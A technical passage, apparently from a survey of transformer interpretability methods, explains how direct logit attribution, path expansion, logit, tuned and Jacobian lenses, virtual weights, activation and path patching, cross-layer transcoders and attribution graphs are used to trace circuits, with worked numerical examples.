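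The scale s depends on the whole stream, so removing one component rescales the contributions of all the others. Suppose the example model uses RMSNorm. The final stream (0.5, 3, 1) has a root mean square of 1.85, so the logit for "Paris" is 3/1.85 = 1.62, and the head's share is 2/1.85 = 1.08. Without the head, and with the MLP layer's output unchanged, the stream is (0.5, 1, 1) and s falls to 0.87. The logit is then 1/0.87 = 1.15, a drop of 0.47, which is less than half the head's share. The difference between the "Paris" and "Rome" logits does fall by the full 1.08, but only because the other components favour neither city.

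In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 124-million-parameter model from 2019. For each attention head, they compared the direct logit attribution for the correct next token with the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream. Over 1,000 texts, the attribution differed from the actual change by an average of 49% of the change's typical size.

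They then removed the normalisation by replacing its variable scale with a fixed average, one normalisation step at a time, and training the model a little more so it could adjust. The gap fell to exactly zero, as the algebra predicts. It was 58% in a control model that had the same amount of extra training but kept its normalisation.

The procedure worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, with only a small loss of accuracy on most texts, though the largest model's predictions became extremely overconfident on a few unusual texts. So these models can run without normalisation once they have finished training. But the altered models are only similar to the originals, so findings about them may not apply exactly to the originals.

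Researchers who study current models mostly keep the normalisation and accept an approximation. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* treats the final RMSNorm in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 as close to a rescaling. The approximation is reasonable for a head whose removal would hardly change the length of the residual stream vector, but much less reasonable for a head that wrote a large part of that vector, as in the example.

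### Components that erase earlier outputs

A later component can also delete a large contribution from an earlier one before it reaches the output. Elhage and colleagues had seen hints of this. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-block language model with a 512-dimensional stream.

They tracked how much of a head's output b was still present in the stream a at later layers with the projection ratio

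(a · b) / |b|²

The ratio is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if nothing is left along its direction. For one head in the first block, the ratio stayed close to 1 through the second block, then fell to about 0.12 after the third block's attention layer. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed about 91% of the earlier head's output.

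The six heads wrote the opposite of the first head's output because they were responding to it. When the researchers subtracted the first head's output from the input that the six heads copy from, the ratio after that layer stayed at 0.91.

Direct logit attribution assigns the first head a positive amount for what it wrote and the erasing heads a negative amount for what they removed. If a head adds 2 to the logit for "Paris" and later heads subtract 1.8, both numbers are correct, but a researcher who looks only at the first head will greatly overestimate its importance. In the four-block model, the erasing heads cancelled on average about 61% of what the first head appeared to add to the logit difference between the two most likely tokens.

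Janiak and colleagues also wrote prompts that exploit this. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". According to direct logit attribution, the first head favours "bottom" over "top". But its attribution stayed the same when the researchers fed the head unrelated text, so it can't have computed the answer from the prompt. The attributions of four other heads changed greatly in the same test. The study covers only one head in one small model, so it doesn't show how common this mistake is. Averaging over many prompts with different correct answers is an easy precaution.

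### Path expansion

Direct logit attribution traces the output back only as far as what a component wrote. In a very simple transformer, we can trace it further, to the input tokens. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, and it works best for a model with one attention layer and no MLP layers.

Let t_j be a vector with a 1 for the token at position j and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The embedding matrix W_E turns it into the stream vector W_E t_j. Head h copies from position j to position i with attention weight A_ij, using its value and output matrices W_V and W_O. Multiplying the final stream by the unembedding W_U, and leaving out normalisation, gives

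logits at i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A_ij W_U W_O W_V W_E t_j

where A, W_O and W_V are different for each head. The first term is the direct path from embedding to unembedding. Each of the others is a path from one input token through one head.

The product W_U W_O W_V W_E is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. It lists how much attending to one token raises the logit of another. For example, if a head reading "keep the wolves at" gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.87, and its table has a 4 for "keep" and "bay", this path adds about 3.5 to the logit for "bay". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, but a researcher can compute any of them from the weights without running the model on any text. The attention weights depend on the text, though a similar table of query and key products shows which tokens attend to which.

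In a three-layer sequential network without activation functions, the output is W_3 W_2 W_1 x, which is a single path and can't be expanded further. In a transformer, a path can go through any of a layer's heads or through the skip connection, so the number of paths multiplies with each layer. Two attention layers with 12 heads each have 1 direct path, 24 paths through one head and 12 × 12 = 144 through two. MLP layers limit the method because their activation function can't be written as a matrix, so a path through an MLP layer doesn't reduce to a table.

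### Reading the middle layers

Researchers also want to know what a network has worked out halfway through. There are several ways to turn the activations h of a middle layer into a prediction:

| Method | Readout | How researchers get the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | softmax(W h + b) | Train it on labelled examples |
| Logit lens | softmax(W_U norm(h)) | Reuse the model's unembedding |
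| Tuned lens | softmax(W_U norm(A h + b)) | Train A and b to match the model's final prediction |
| Jacobian lens | softmax(W_U norm(J h)) | Average the effect of small changes over many texts |

Linear probes work in any network. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who introduced them in 2016, trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's activations without changing the network. In the ConvNets they studied, probes on deeper layers were more accurate.

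This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because a linear probe can only use information that a weighted sum can extract. Suppose two neurons, a and b, each output 0 or 1, and the label is 1 if exactly one of them outputs 1. No weighted sum of a and b separates the two labels. If the next layer passes on a and b and adds a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1), it adds no information, but a probe can now recover the label exactly as a + b − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1).

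A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only detect what the researcher has chosen to label. It may also detect information that the network never uses.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It treats a middle layer as if it were the last, which amounts to cutting the sum off early, and it needs no labels or training. In the Paris example, the stream before the MLP layer is (1, 2, 0), so the logit lens gives "Paris" a logit of 2 and "Rome" a logit of 0. "Paris" already leads by 2, and the MLP layer doesn't change that gap.

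A typical sequential network has no equivalent. VGG's last layer takes 4,096 activations, so it can't accept the output of a convolutional layer, which has a different size. Equal widths wouldn't solve the problem. We could shuffle the neurons of one middle layer and reorder the weights on either side to match without changing the network's output, but applying the output weights to that layer would then match them with the wrong neurons. In a transformer, we can't shuffle the coordinates of the residual stream at one layer alone, because the skip connection carries them on to the next.

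The stream keeps its coordinates, but features often change direction from layer to layer, as the crosscoder results showed. Hewitt also argues that nothing in the architecture guarantees the logit lens shows what the model is about to output. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), Nora Belrose and colleagues tested the method in 2023 and found it unreliable in early layers, biased towards certain tokens and completely ineffective on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

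As a remedy, Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens, which applies a trained correction at each layer before the unembedding. Researchers have used both kinds of lens to show that predictions form gradually over the layers, and that some multilingual models pass through something close to English before they produce another language.

But the tuned lens is trained to predict the final answer, so it can learn to infer that answer from indirect clues. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison in which the model had to get from a question to "red" by way of Mars. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model, and the intermediate step "Mars" appeared only lower in its list. In the earliest layers, the lens's matrix changed almost nothing, and the added constant b accounted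 for nearly all of its effect. Because b is the same for every text, the lens's output in those layers depended little on its input.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published an alternative in July 2026. The Jacobian lens is based on what a layer's activations do to the output, and it includes outputs at later positions. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one output number per unit of a very small change in one input number. The inputs here are the coordinates of the stream at layer l and position t, and the outputs are those of the final stream at position t′. For each layer, the researchers compute

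J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The prompts resemble the texts that models train on. Multiplying a stream vector by J_l estimates its typical effect on the final stream, and the usual unembedding turns the result into a ranked list of words.

Averaging over prompts matters because a single prompt's Jacobian mixes what a direction generally means with how the model uses it in that text. Including later positions matters because a model often computes something long before outputting it. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently computing 3² − 2. At a position in the middle of the copied sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at successively higher layers, though none of these words appeared in the model's output.

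Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six kinds of task in which the model has to compute a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens found these concepts more reliably than the other two on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step factual questions and large on others, such as correcting typos. The difference was greatest in the earlier middle layers, where the logit lens often gave fragments of words. In the last few layers, all three lenses agreed. The Jacobian lens was the worst at predicting the next token in most layers, but it isn't designed for that.

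The lens's readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the model. The model may not yet have formed concepts that can be expressed in words, or it may represent them in a way that the average can't capture so far from the output. The researchers couldn't tell which. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the lens to study uncertainty, avoids the problem by reading every model at two thirds of its depth.

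Anthropic also invited an outside researcher to review the work. The reviewer's team reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with only 25 prompts. The reviewer described the lens as a crude but useful approximation, better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, and noted that it can only identify concepts that have their own token. The reviewer also attributed most of the measured advantage over the logit lens to the later positions, because versions limited to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

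### Readable information and used information

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, tested whether a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, uses the words that lenses show. One of their prompts asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. With the Jacobian lens, "Texas" is readable at "Dallas" and at the last position, just before the answer. In questions like this one, replacing the state's direction at the city name with that of another state could redirect the answer in 92% to 98% of cases, for example from Austin to Sacramento. But they found that the model didn't use the state at the last position, although it was just as readable there.

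The two lenses also give different directions for the same word, which suit different edits. Adding the logit lens direction at the last position made the model say "Tokyo" next from layer 6 to 8 onwards, out of 34 layers, while the Jacobian lens direction worked only from layers 22 to 30. The Jacobian lens direction worked better for replacing "France" with "Japan" inside the prompt, so that the model would work out the new capital itself. At the best layer for this edit, it succeeded in 73% of cases, compared with 2% for the logit lens direction.

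For antonyms and translations, the replacement almost never worked with either lens. The vector contained the information, because copying the entire vector from another prompt worked at least 80% of the time. Zahedi and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens was worse at reading words with many meanings, and they suggest that averaging is the cause. A country's name has much the same effect in every text, but the effect of "flat" depends on which sense is meant, so much of that effect cancels out in the average.

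### What makes the average informative?

The averaged Jacobian exists for any differentiable network, including an MLP. (A ReLU has no slope exactly at zero, but this hardly matters in practice.) We can therefore ask what it is about a transformer that makes the average informative, and the skip connections are the obvious candidate. Let F_k be the Jacobian of what layer k adds, and look only at the effect of a position on itself. Two transformer layers together have the Jacobian

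(I + F_2)(I + F_1) = I + F_1 + F_2 + F_2 F_1

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. In a sequential network, only a product like F_2 F_1 remains. The F terms depend on the text and may cancel when we average them, but I is always the same. Keeping only I gives the logit lens.

This explains why the lenses agree near the output, where few F terms remain, but not why the Jacobian lens does better earlier on. In Gemma 3 4B, Zahedi and colleagues compared the two lenses' directions for the same words on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. The average was 0.79 at layer 33 and 0.06 at layer 8. The other terms must therefore dominate in the early layers, and they are useful only if they are similar from text to text.

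Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, make this precise. For any direction v of length 1, the size of its averaged effect is

|J v| = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

where a is the average size of the effect, ρ_τ measures how well the effects on different later positions agree, and ρ_c how well the effects in different texts agree. Both ρ values lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that a direction changes an output by 4 in one text and by −2 in another, equally at all later positions. The average size is 3, but the average effect is only 1, so ρ_τ is 1 and ρ_c is 1/3. In four open language models, the directions that the lens ranked highest did have larger and more consistent effects than random directions. The lens is therefore biased towards concepts that affect many later words in the same way, such as a text's topic, and against fast-changing information such as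 grammar.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) offers a competing explanation. It proves that if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the average Jacobian equals the best straight-line fit from the middle layer to the average of present and later outputs. For example, if f(h) = h³ and h is drawn from a standard bell curve, the slope 3h² averages 3, and the best-fitting line also has a slope of 3. The two can differ when the distribution isn't Gaussian. If h is always 1 or −1, then h³ = h, so the best-fitting line has a slope of 1, while 3h² still averages 3. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, partly because of the outlier dimensions in the stream. Yan and colleagues allow for this error and find that it grows with distance from the output, which may partly explain the noise in early layers.

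Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, show how much averaging cancels. They applied the lens across 39 layers of Qwen 3.6 27B, on a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". The most likely token under the lens matched the model's own prediction only 2% of the time, so most of the state had been lost, but "Italy" was still readable because a few directions with consistent effects had survived the averaging.

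They also found that a residual stream isn't enough. Ouro, another of their models, runs the same 48 layers four times, and its training requires the stream to be readable as tokens at the end of every loop. The lens could carry "Italy" forward within a loop but not from one loop to the next, though the concept was present on both sides of the boundary. They think a single averaged matrix can't capture this step because each loop turns its results into token-like form and the next loop encodes them anew.

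Attention isn't necessary either. Mamba models have a residual stream but no attention. They pass information between positions through a recurrent state, a memory that they update at every token. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026), the lens recovered intermediate concepts from Mamba's residual stream, and often recovered them more reliably from the recurrent state. On order-of-operations problems, the recovery score for Mamba-2 was 0.46 from the stream and 0.80 from the state, where 1 is perfect. The models also differ from transformers in training and size, so these scores don't isolate the effect of architecture.

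The most relevant evidence on plain sequential networks predates the Jacobian lens. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) studied how similar an untrained network's slopes are for different inputs. In a plain ReLU network, the correlation between slopes halves with every layer, so after 20 layers it is about one in a million. With skip connections and suitable normalisation, it falls only as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. The nearly uncorrelated slopes of a deep plain network would largely cancel when averaged, which suggests that skip connections help the Jacobian lens. However, Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to make the slopes of plain networks more alike.

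Averaging the squares of the slopes keeps them from cancelling. Slopes of 2 and −2 average 0, but their squares average 4. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, used the matrix version, the average of JᵀJ, to find which directions in an early layer of an image network matter most to its output. Their aim was to measure how different two images look to people. In one vision transformer, keeping only the most important directions raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.784 to 0.850. The method also worked with 13 other networks, including the sequential VGG16. It measures how strongly a direction matters but not what it stands for, because squaring removes the sign and direction of the effect.

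A direct test would fit the Jacobian lens to trained networks that differ only in their skip connections. Ordinary transformers hardly learn without skip connections, but ConvNets do, so the test could use ConvNets, with class names in place of words. These ConvNets could be deep, since Balduzzi and colleagues trained networks of about 200 layers without skip connections by choosing starting weights that make each network behave like a linear one at first.

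## How are circuits traced when every layer can feed every later one?

In a sequential network, researchers can trace a circuit one layer at a time. In a transformer, a head or neuron can use the output of any earlier layer, so researchers have many more links to check. They can measure these links from the weights alone, but the weights don't show which ones the model uses on a particular text. To find that out, they run the model on the text, replace some activations and measure how the output changes.

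### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced circuits in InceptionV1, a sequential ConvNet from 2014, by reading its weights. They treat neurons (or directions that mix several neurons) as the nodes of a circuit and the weights between them as its links. They define these links only between adjacent layers.

One of the main examples is a circuit that detects curves. InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four consecutive layers, and researchers have studied those in the third, 3b, most closely. Each of these neurons responds to curves at a particular angle, with a radius of around 60 pixels. The layer before 3b, 3a, contains simpler curve detectors.

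A 5×5 grid of weights links an early curve detector to a later one. If both respond most to curves at similar angles, the positive weights form the shape of the curve, and the weights around them are negative or close to zero. The later detector therefore responds most strongly when the early one is active all along an arc. If the two respond most to curves at opposite angles, the weights along the arc are negative.

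Suppose five of the 25 weights are 1 and form an arc, and the other 20 are −0.5. An early detector with an activation of 2 at all five positions on the arc adds 10 to the later neuron's total. If its five active positions instead form a straight line that shares two positions with the arc, it adds only 4 − 3 = 1.

Other experiments support this reading of the weights. For *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly they activated one of the 3b neurons. The neuron's strongest activations came from images with curves at the right angle. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a curve-detecting network from scratch, based on the algorithm they had found in InceptionV1. Its neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did, across a range of radii and angles. The algorithm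 is therefore enough to detect curves, although the original neurons also have many small weights that nobody has explained.

The same approach works over several layers. Olah and colleagues followed a circuit for dog heads through four layers of InceptionV1. The network has separate neurons for heads that face left and heads that face right, and each group inhibits the other. Later neurons combine the two groups and respond to a head facing either way.

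Polysemantic neurons make such circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds another neuron with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

### Links across a ReLU

Even between neighbouring blocks of InceptionV1, the weights don't fully describe how one block affects the next. The branch that contains the 5×5 convolution starts with a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, and there is a ReLU between the two. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together and ignore the ReLU, so the grids described above are approximations.

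Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, call such products expanded weights. One can extend them over more layers by ignoring the ReLUs in between. This made one circuit easier to understand. A neuron in 3b gets its strongest inputs from several neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. The expanded weights from one layer further back show that together these inputs detect a lack of colour in the centre of the neuron's receptive field.

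Expanded weights can also hide a strong link. Some neurons in 3b detect boundaries between areas of fine detail and smooth areas, whichever side the detail is on. In a simplified version, a is the amount of detail on the left and b is the amount on the right. Two neurons in between compute ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), and the boundary detector adds their outputs. The expanded weight from a is 1 − 1 = 0, so a appears to have no effect. But increasing a raises the detector's output when a is larger than b and lowers it when a is smaller. If a rises from 3 to 4 while b is 1, the output rises from 2 to 3. If a rises from 1 to 2 while b is 4, the output falls from 3 to 2.

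### Virtual weights

In a transformer, no activation function acts on the residual stream between one component's output weights and a later component's input weights. Virtual weights can therefore link distant layers without ignoring a ReLU. They ignore only the scaling factor from normalisation.

Suppose a neuron in layer 2 has output weights (3, 4, 0) and a neuron in layer 9 has input weights (0, 2, 0). The virtual weight between them is 3 × 0 + 4 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 8. If the first neuron's activation is 0.5, it directly adds 8 × 0.5 = 4 to the second neuron's input. Layers 3 to 8 can add other amounts, including a −4 that cancels this contribution, but those amounts come through separate links.

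The number of possible links grows quickly with depth. GPT-2 Small has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each, and every head can link directly to any head in a later layer. There are 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs of layers, each with 12 × 12 = 144 pairs of heads, which makes 9,504 pairs of heads that can be directly linked. If the same layers formed a sequential network, only the 11 pairs of adjacent layers could have direct links, which would reduce the number to 1,584.

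An earlier head can affect a later one in three ways, because a head reads the stream through separate query, key and value matrices. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. In the table, W_QK is short for W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV for W_O W_V. The number 1 marks the earlier head and 2 the later one.

| Type of link | What the earlier head changes | Product of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | The later head's query, at the position it reads for | W_QK(2)ᵀ W_OV(1) |
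| K-composition | The later head's keys, at the positions it may read from | W_QK(2) W_OV(1) |
| V-composition | The information that the later head copies | W_OV(2) W_OV(1) |

Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends. V-composition makes two heads act like a single head that moves information in two steps. For example, two heads that each copy from the previous position can together copy from two positions back.

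To measure a link, Elhage and colleagues use the composition score. For K-composition it is

|W_QK(2) W_OV(1)| / (|W_QK(2)| × |W_OV(1)|)

where |·| is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the norms prevents a pair from scoring highly just because its weights are large.

### The induction circuit

The induction circuit shows what a link between layers can do. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, the circuit raises the probability of "Potter". It needs two heads in different layers:

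1. At every position, a previous-token head copies information about the token before it. At "Potter", it writes to the stream that the previous token was "Harry".
2. At the second "Harry", an induction head computes a query for "Harry". Its keys depend on what the previous-token head wrote, so the query matches the key at "Potter".
3. The induction head copies "Potter" from that position and raises the logit for "Potter".

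The heads connect through K-composition. A model with a single attention layer can't do this because each of its keys depends only on that key's own token and position, not on the previous token.

The induction head uses two things from the stream at "Potter": the embedding, which identifies the token to copy, and the output of the previous-token head, which makes the key match. In a sequential version, the first layer would have to pass on both, but in a transformer the skip connection carries the embedding, so the previous-token head only has to add its own information.

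Elhage and colleagues found this circuit in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Only one head in the first layer had significant K-composition with heads in the second, and it attended mainly to the previous token. They found no significant Q- or V-composition. They later published a corrected diagram of these scores because a bug had affected the original.

To test their explanation, they gave the model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. Ordinary knowledge of language doesn't help with such a text, but the induction heads still attended to the right positions. They also removed the effects of V-composition while keeping every head's attention weights fixed, which barely changed the model's predictions.

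### A map of all the links

Elhage and colleagues computed composition scores for small models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) computes them for every possible link between heads, neurons, embedding and unembedding in seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M and three Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 Small has about 630 million possible links, nearly all of them between neurons.

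The strength of a link is the coupling coefficient,

C = |RW| / (|R| × |W|)

where W is the matrix through which one component writes and R the matrix through which another reads. For two heads, C is the composition score. For two neurons, it is the cosine of the angle between their weights, ignoring the sign. In the example above, the weights (3, 4, 0) and (0, 2, 0) have lengths of 5 and 2, so C is 8/(5 × 2) = 0.8.

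Rotating either side at random gives an average C² of exactly 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the stream. In the three-dimensional example, C² is 0.64 and the chance level is 0.33. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the chance level is about 0.0013, which corresponds to a C of about 0.036.

In each of the seven models, 70% to 89% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance, averaged over the three types of composition. In untrained models, only 2% to 3% were that far off on either side. Some pairs couple more strongly than chance would predict. Others couple more weakly, because the later head reads directions in which the earlier one writes less than chance would predict. In GPT-2 Small, 55% of pairs were above chance for K-composition and 34% were below. For V-composition, 25% were above and 65% were below, which fits Elhage and colleagues' finding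 that V-composition is rare.

These percentages can include pairs of heads that are only weakly linked. With many dimensions, C² varies little by chance, so even a weak link can lie many standard deviations above 1/d. Wang therefore applies a stricter test that compares each link with others of the same type that span the same number of layers. Only 1,051 of the 28,512 possible links between heads in GPT-2 Small pass it. These links span a median of five layers, compared with four for all possible links, so many strong direct links skip several layers.

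The map also reveals the induction circuit without any information about what the heads do. An algorithm that groups strongly linked heads put all five known induction heads of GPT-2 Small into the same group of 30. Each induction head's strongest K-composition came from the same previous-token head.

Wang then tested whether this group carries out copying. The model received 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. A model that can copy predicts the second half much better than the first, and the size of this improvement measures its copying ability. When Wang substituted average values for what the 30 heads had copied from other positions, 94.7% of the improvement disappeared. For random groups with the same number of heads in each layer, the median was 1.9%. Doing this to only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, so the map also includes other heads that contribute to copying.

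Another experiment is less convincing. Wang used the map to choose two directions in the stream and deleted them at every layer. This removed 82% to 96% of the copying ability in six models, but it also made them worse at predicting ordinary text. In the largest Pythia model, the loss on that text rose by 8.6. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, so that probability typically became more than 5,000 times smaller. The two directions are necessary for copying, but in that model they are clearly necessary for almost everything else too.

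A more basic limit, which Wang acknowledges, is that the map shows which links the weights allow, not which ones the model uses on a given text. A strong link has no effect if the earlier head writes nothing relevant or the later head attends elsewhere.

### Activation patching

To find the links a model uses, researchers change its activations during a run. The usual example is indirect object identification, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied in GPT-2 Small. The model has to continue a sentence such as

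"After Anna and Peter arrived at the office, Peter handed a letter to"

with "Anna", the name that occurs only once.

Activation patching compares this clean prompt with a corrupted one that has a different answer. For instance, we can change the second "Peter" to "Anna", so the right answer becomes "Peter". We run the model on both prompts and save the activations. Then we run the clean prompt again, but replace one head's output with its output from the corrupted run.

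Suppose the logit for "Anna" is 3 higher than the logit for "Peter" on the clean prompt, but only 1 higher after the replacement. The head's output then accounts for 2 of the 3 logits of difference. Unlike direct logit attribution, this measurement includes the head's effects on later layers.

But activation patching doesn't show which later heads pass the effect on. Path patching does this by changing what one component receives from another while leaving everything else the same. The residual stream makes this easy, because the receiving head's input is a sum. If a is what the sending head wrote on the clean prompt and a′ what it wrote on the corrupted one, we give the receiving head

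x − a + a′

instead of the stream x. For example, if x is (2, 3, 1), a is (0, 2, 0) and a′ is (0, −1, 0), the receiving head gets (2, 0, 1). All other heads still read (2, 3, 1). We can also change only the receiving head's query, key or value, to find out which type of composition is at work.

In a sequential network, we can do the same only for two neurons in adjacent layers. Neurons further apart have no direct link to change, so one can affect the other only through the neurons in between.

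Researchers usually work backwards from the output, finding the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used path patching in this way to compare models trained in different languages, notes that the method only identifies important heads. Researchers still have to work out what each head does. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops path patching into a general way of stating and testing claims about which paths matter.

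### The circuit for finding the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues found a circuit of 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Heads in the earlier layers detect that "Peter" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject of the sentence) use this information to change the queries of name-mover heads in later layers, so that these attend less to "Peter". The name-mover heads then attend mainly to "Anna" and copy it to the output. S-inhibition heads thus influence name-mover heads through Q-composition.

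The researchers checked whether the circuit could perform the task without the other heads, whether it left out important heads and whether every head in it was needed. The results supported their explanation but showed it was incomplete. The model also makes mistakes on the task. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 Small chose the right name in 79.7% of cases.

### What a replacement cuts off

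How much we learn from replacing activations depends on how much of the network's state we replace. If we replace the streams after layer 6 at every position with those from the corrupted run, the model gives exactly the same output as on the corrupted prompt. Replacing all the activations of one layer in VGG has the same effect, so a complete replacement cuts off all influence from earlier layers in both designs.

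Replacing only layer 6's output in a transformer leaves the embedding and the outputs of layers 1 to 5 in the residual stream, where they still feed into later layers.

Replacing the stream at a single position doesn't cut off earlier influence either. Suppose we replace the stream only at the second "Peter", after a middle layer. If an earlier head has already copied the information that "Peter" occurs twice to the last position, the replacement doesn't affect that copy. Later heads can also still read both names from the start of the sentence. So even if the output stays the same, the model may have used the information at the position we changed. ConvNets have a milder form of this problem, because later layers can get overlapping information from neighbouring positions, but only within their kernels' reach.

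### Cross-layer transcoders

Heads and whole MLP layers are often too coarse to explain a behaviour, so researchers also build circuits from the features of transcoders, which approximate MLP layers. But separate transcoders, like separate autoencoders, can find the same feature at many layers. If MLP layers 5 to 8 all strengthen a feature for "Texas", the circuit contains a chain of four "Texas" features, all representing one idea.

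In 2025, researchers at Anthropic addressed this with the cross-layer transcoder, which they described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues). Each feature reads the stream at one layer but can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. If f_k is the list of feature values at layer k, the predicted output of the MLP at layer l is

ŷ_l = D_(1→l) f_1 + D_(2→l) f_2 + … + D_(l→l) f_l

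where each D is a learned matrix. In the example, a single "Texas" feature at layer 5 can now account for what all four MLP layers write about Texas. This removes three steps from the chain.

The stream would keep "Texas" available even without these extra outputs. The outputs are useful because later MLP layers often add more of what the stream already contains.

This shortcut can misrepresent how the model computes a result. If layers 6 to 8 compute it in stages, for example, a cross-layer transcoder may still learn to predict it directly from layer 5. The transcoder's outputs would be correct, but the circuit would omit the intermediate steps.

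### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph uses these features to explain one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens. To draw the links, researchers replace the MLP layers with the transcoder's features and fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for the prompt. The input to each feature's activation function is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Each contribution is the earlier node's value multiplied by the virtual weight between the two nodes and, if the path goes through an attention head, by that head's attention weight.

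For example, suppose a "Dallas" feature has a value of 2, the virtual weight from it through one head to a "Texas" feature is 3, and the head gives the position of "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.5. The link then contributes 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the input of "Texas". A full graph can have a huge number of links, so the researchers keep only those that matter most for the output.

The replacement only approximates the original model. When Anthropic replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with its largest cross-layer transcoder, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. For a single prompt, the researchers correct for this by adding the transcoder's errors to the graph as extra nodes. The graph then reproduces the original output exactly, but nobody knows what the error nodes represent. Because the attention weights are fixed,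 the graph also doesn't show why the heads attended where they did, which is the most important step in the induction circuit.

The researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis. They test it by strengthening or suppressing a group of features in the original model and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### Interference weights

Virtual weights are very noisy, which is one reason to trace a separate graph for each prompt. Every link between features passes through the residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than there are features, so training can't set each link separately. Some pairs of features therefore end up with interference weights, strong links that do nothing useful or make predictions worse.

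*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) demonstrates interference weights in a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The direct path from embedding to unembedding has a virtual weight for every pair of tokens, or about 16.8 million. But the two matrices that produce these weights have only about 2.1 million entries, so training can't set each virtual weight independently.

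In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict the last token, "E", after "IN". On the direct path, the largest virtual weight from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this link affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The model can tolerate it because other paths usually outweigh it.

After replacing the MLP layer with transcoder features, the researchers wrote the whole model as about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times its original 2.9 million parameters. They measured how much each weight changes the model's output and, for a sample, whether removing the weight makes the predictions better or worse. The size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to whether it was helpful. The largest weights were the most useful for some features, such as one that detects Chinese text, but were interference for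 others.

Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01, which typically corresponds to a drop of about 1% in the probability of the correct token. But the researchers estimate that even a single-layer model would have tens of millions of helpful weights left. They suspect that a better choice of features would help more than a better way of filtering weights.

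Turner and colleagues also mention that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, many virtual weights connect features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Such weights, however large, can't have affected how the model processed those texts. The problem grows with the number of layers, because every feature can have a virtual weight to every feature in a later layer.

### Is there one circuit per task?

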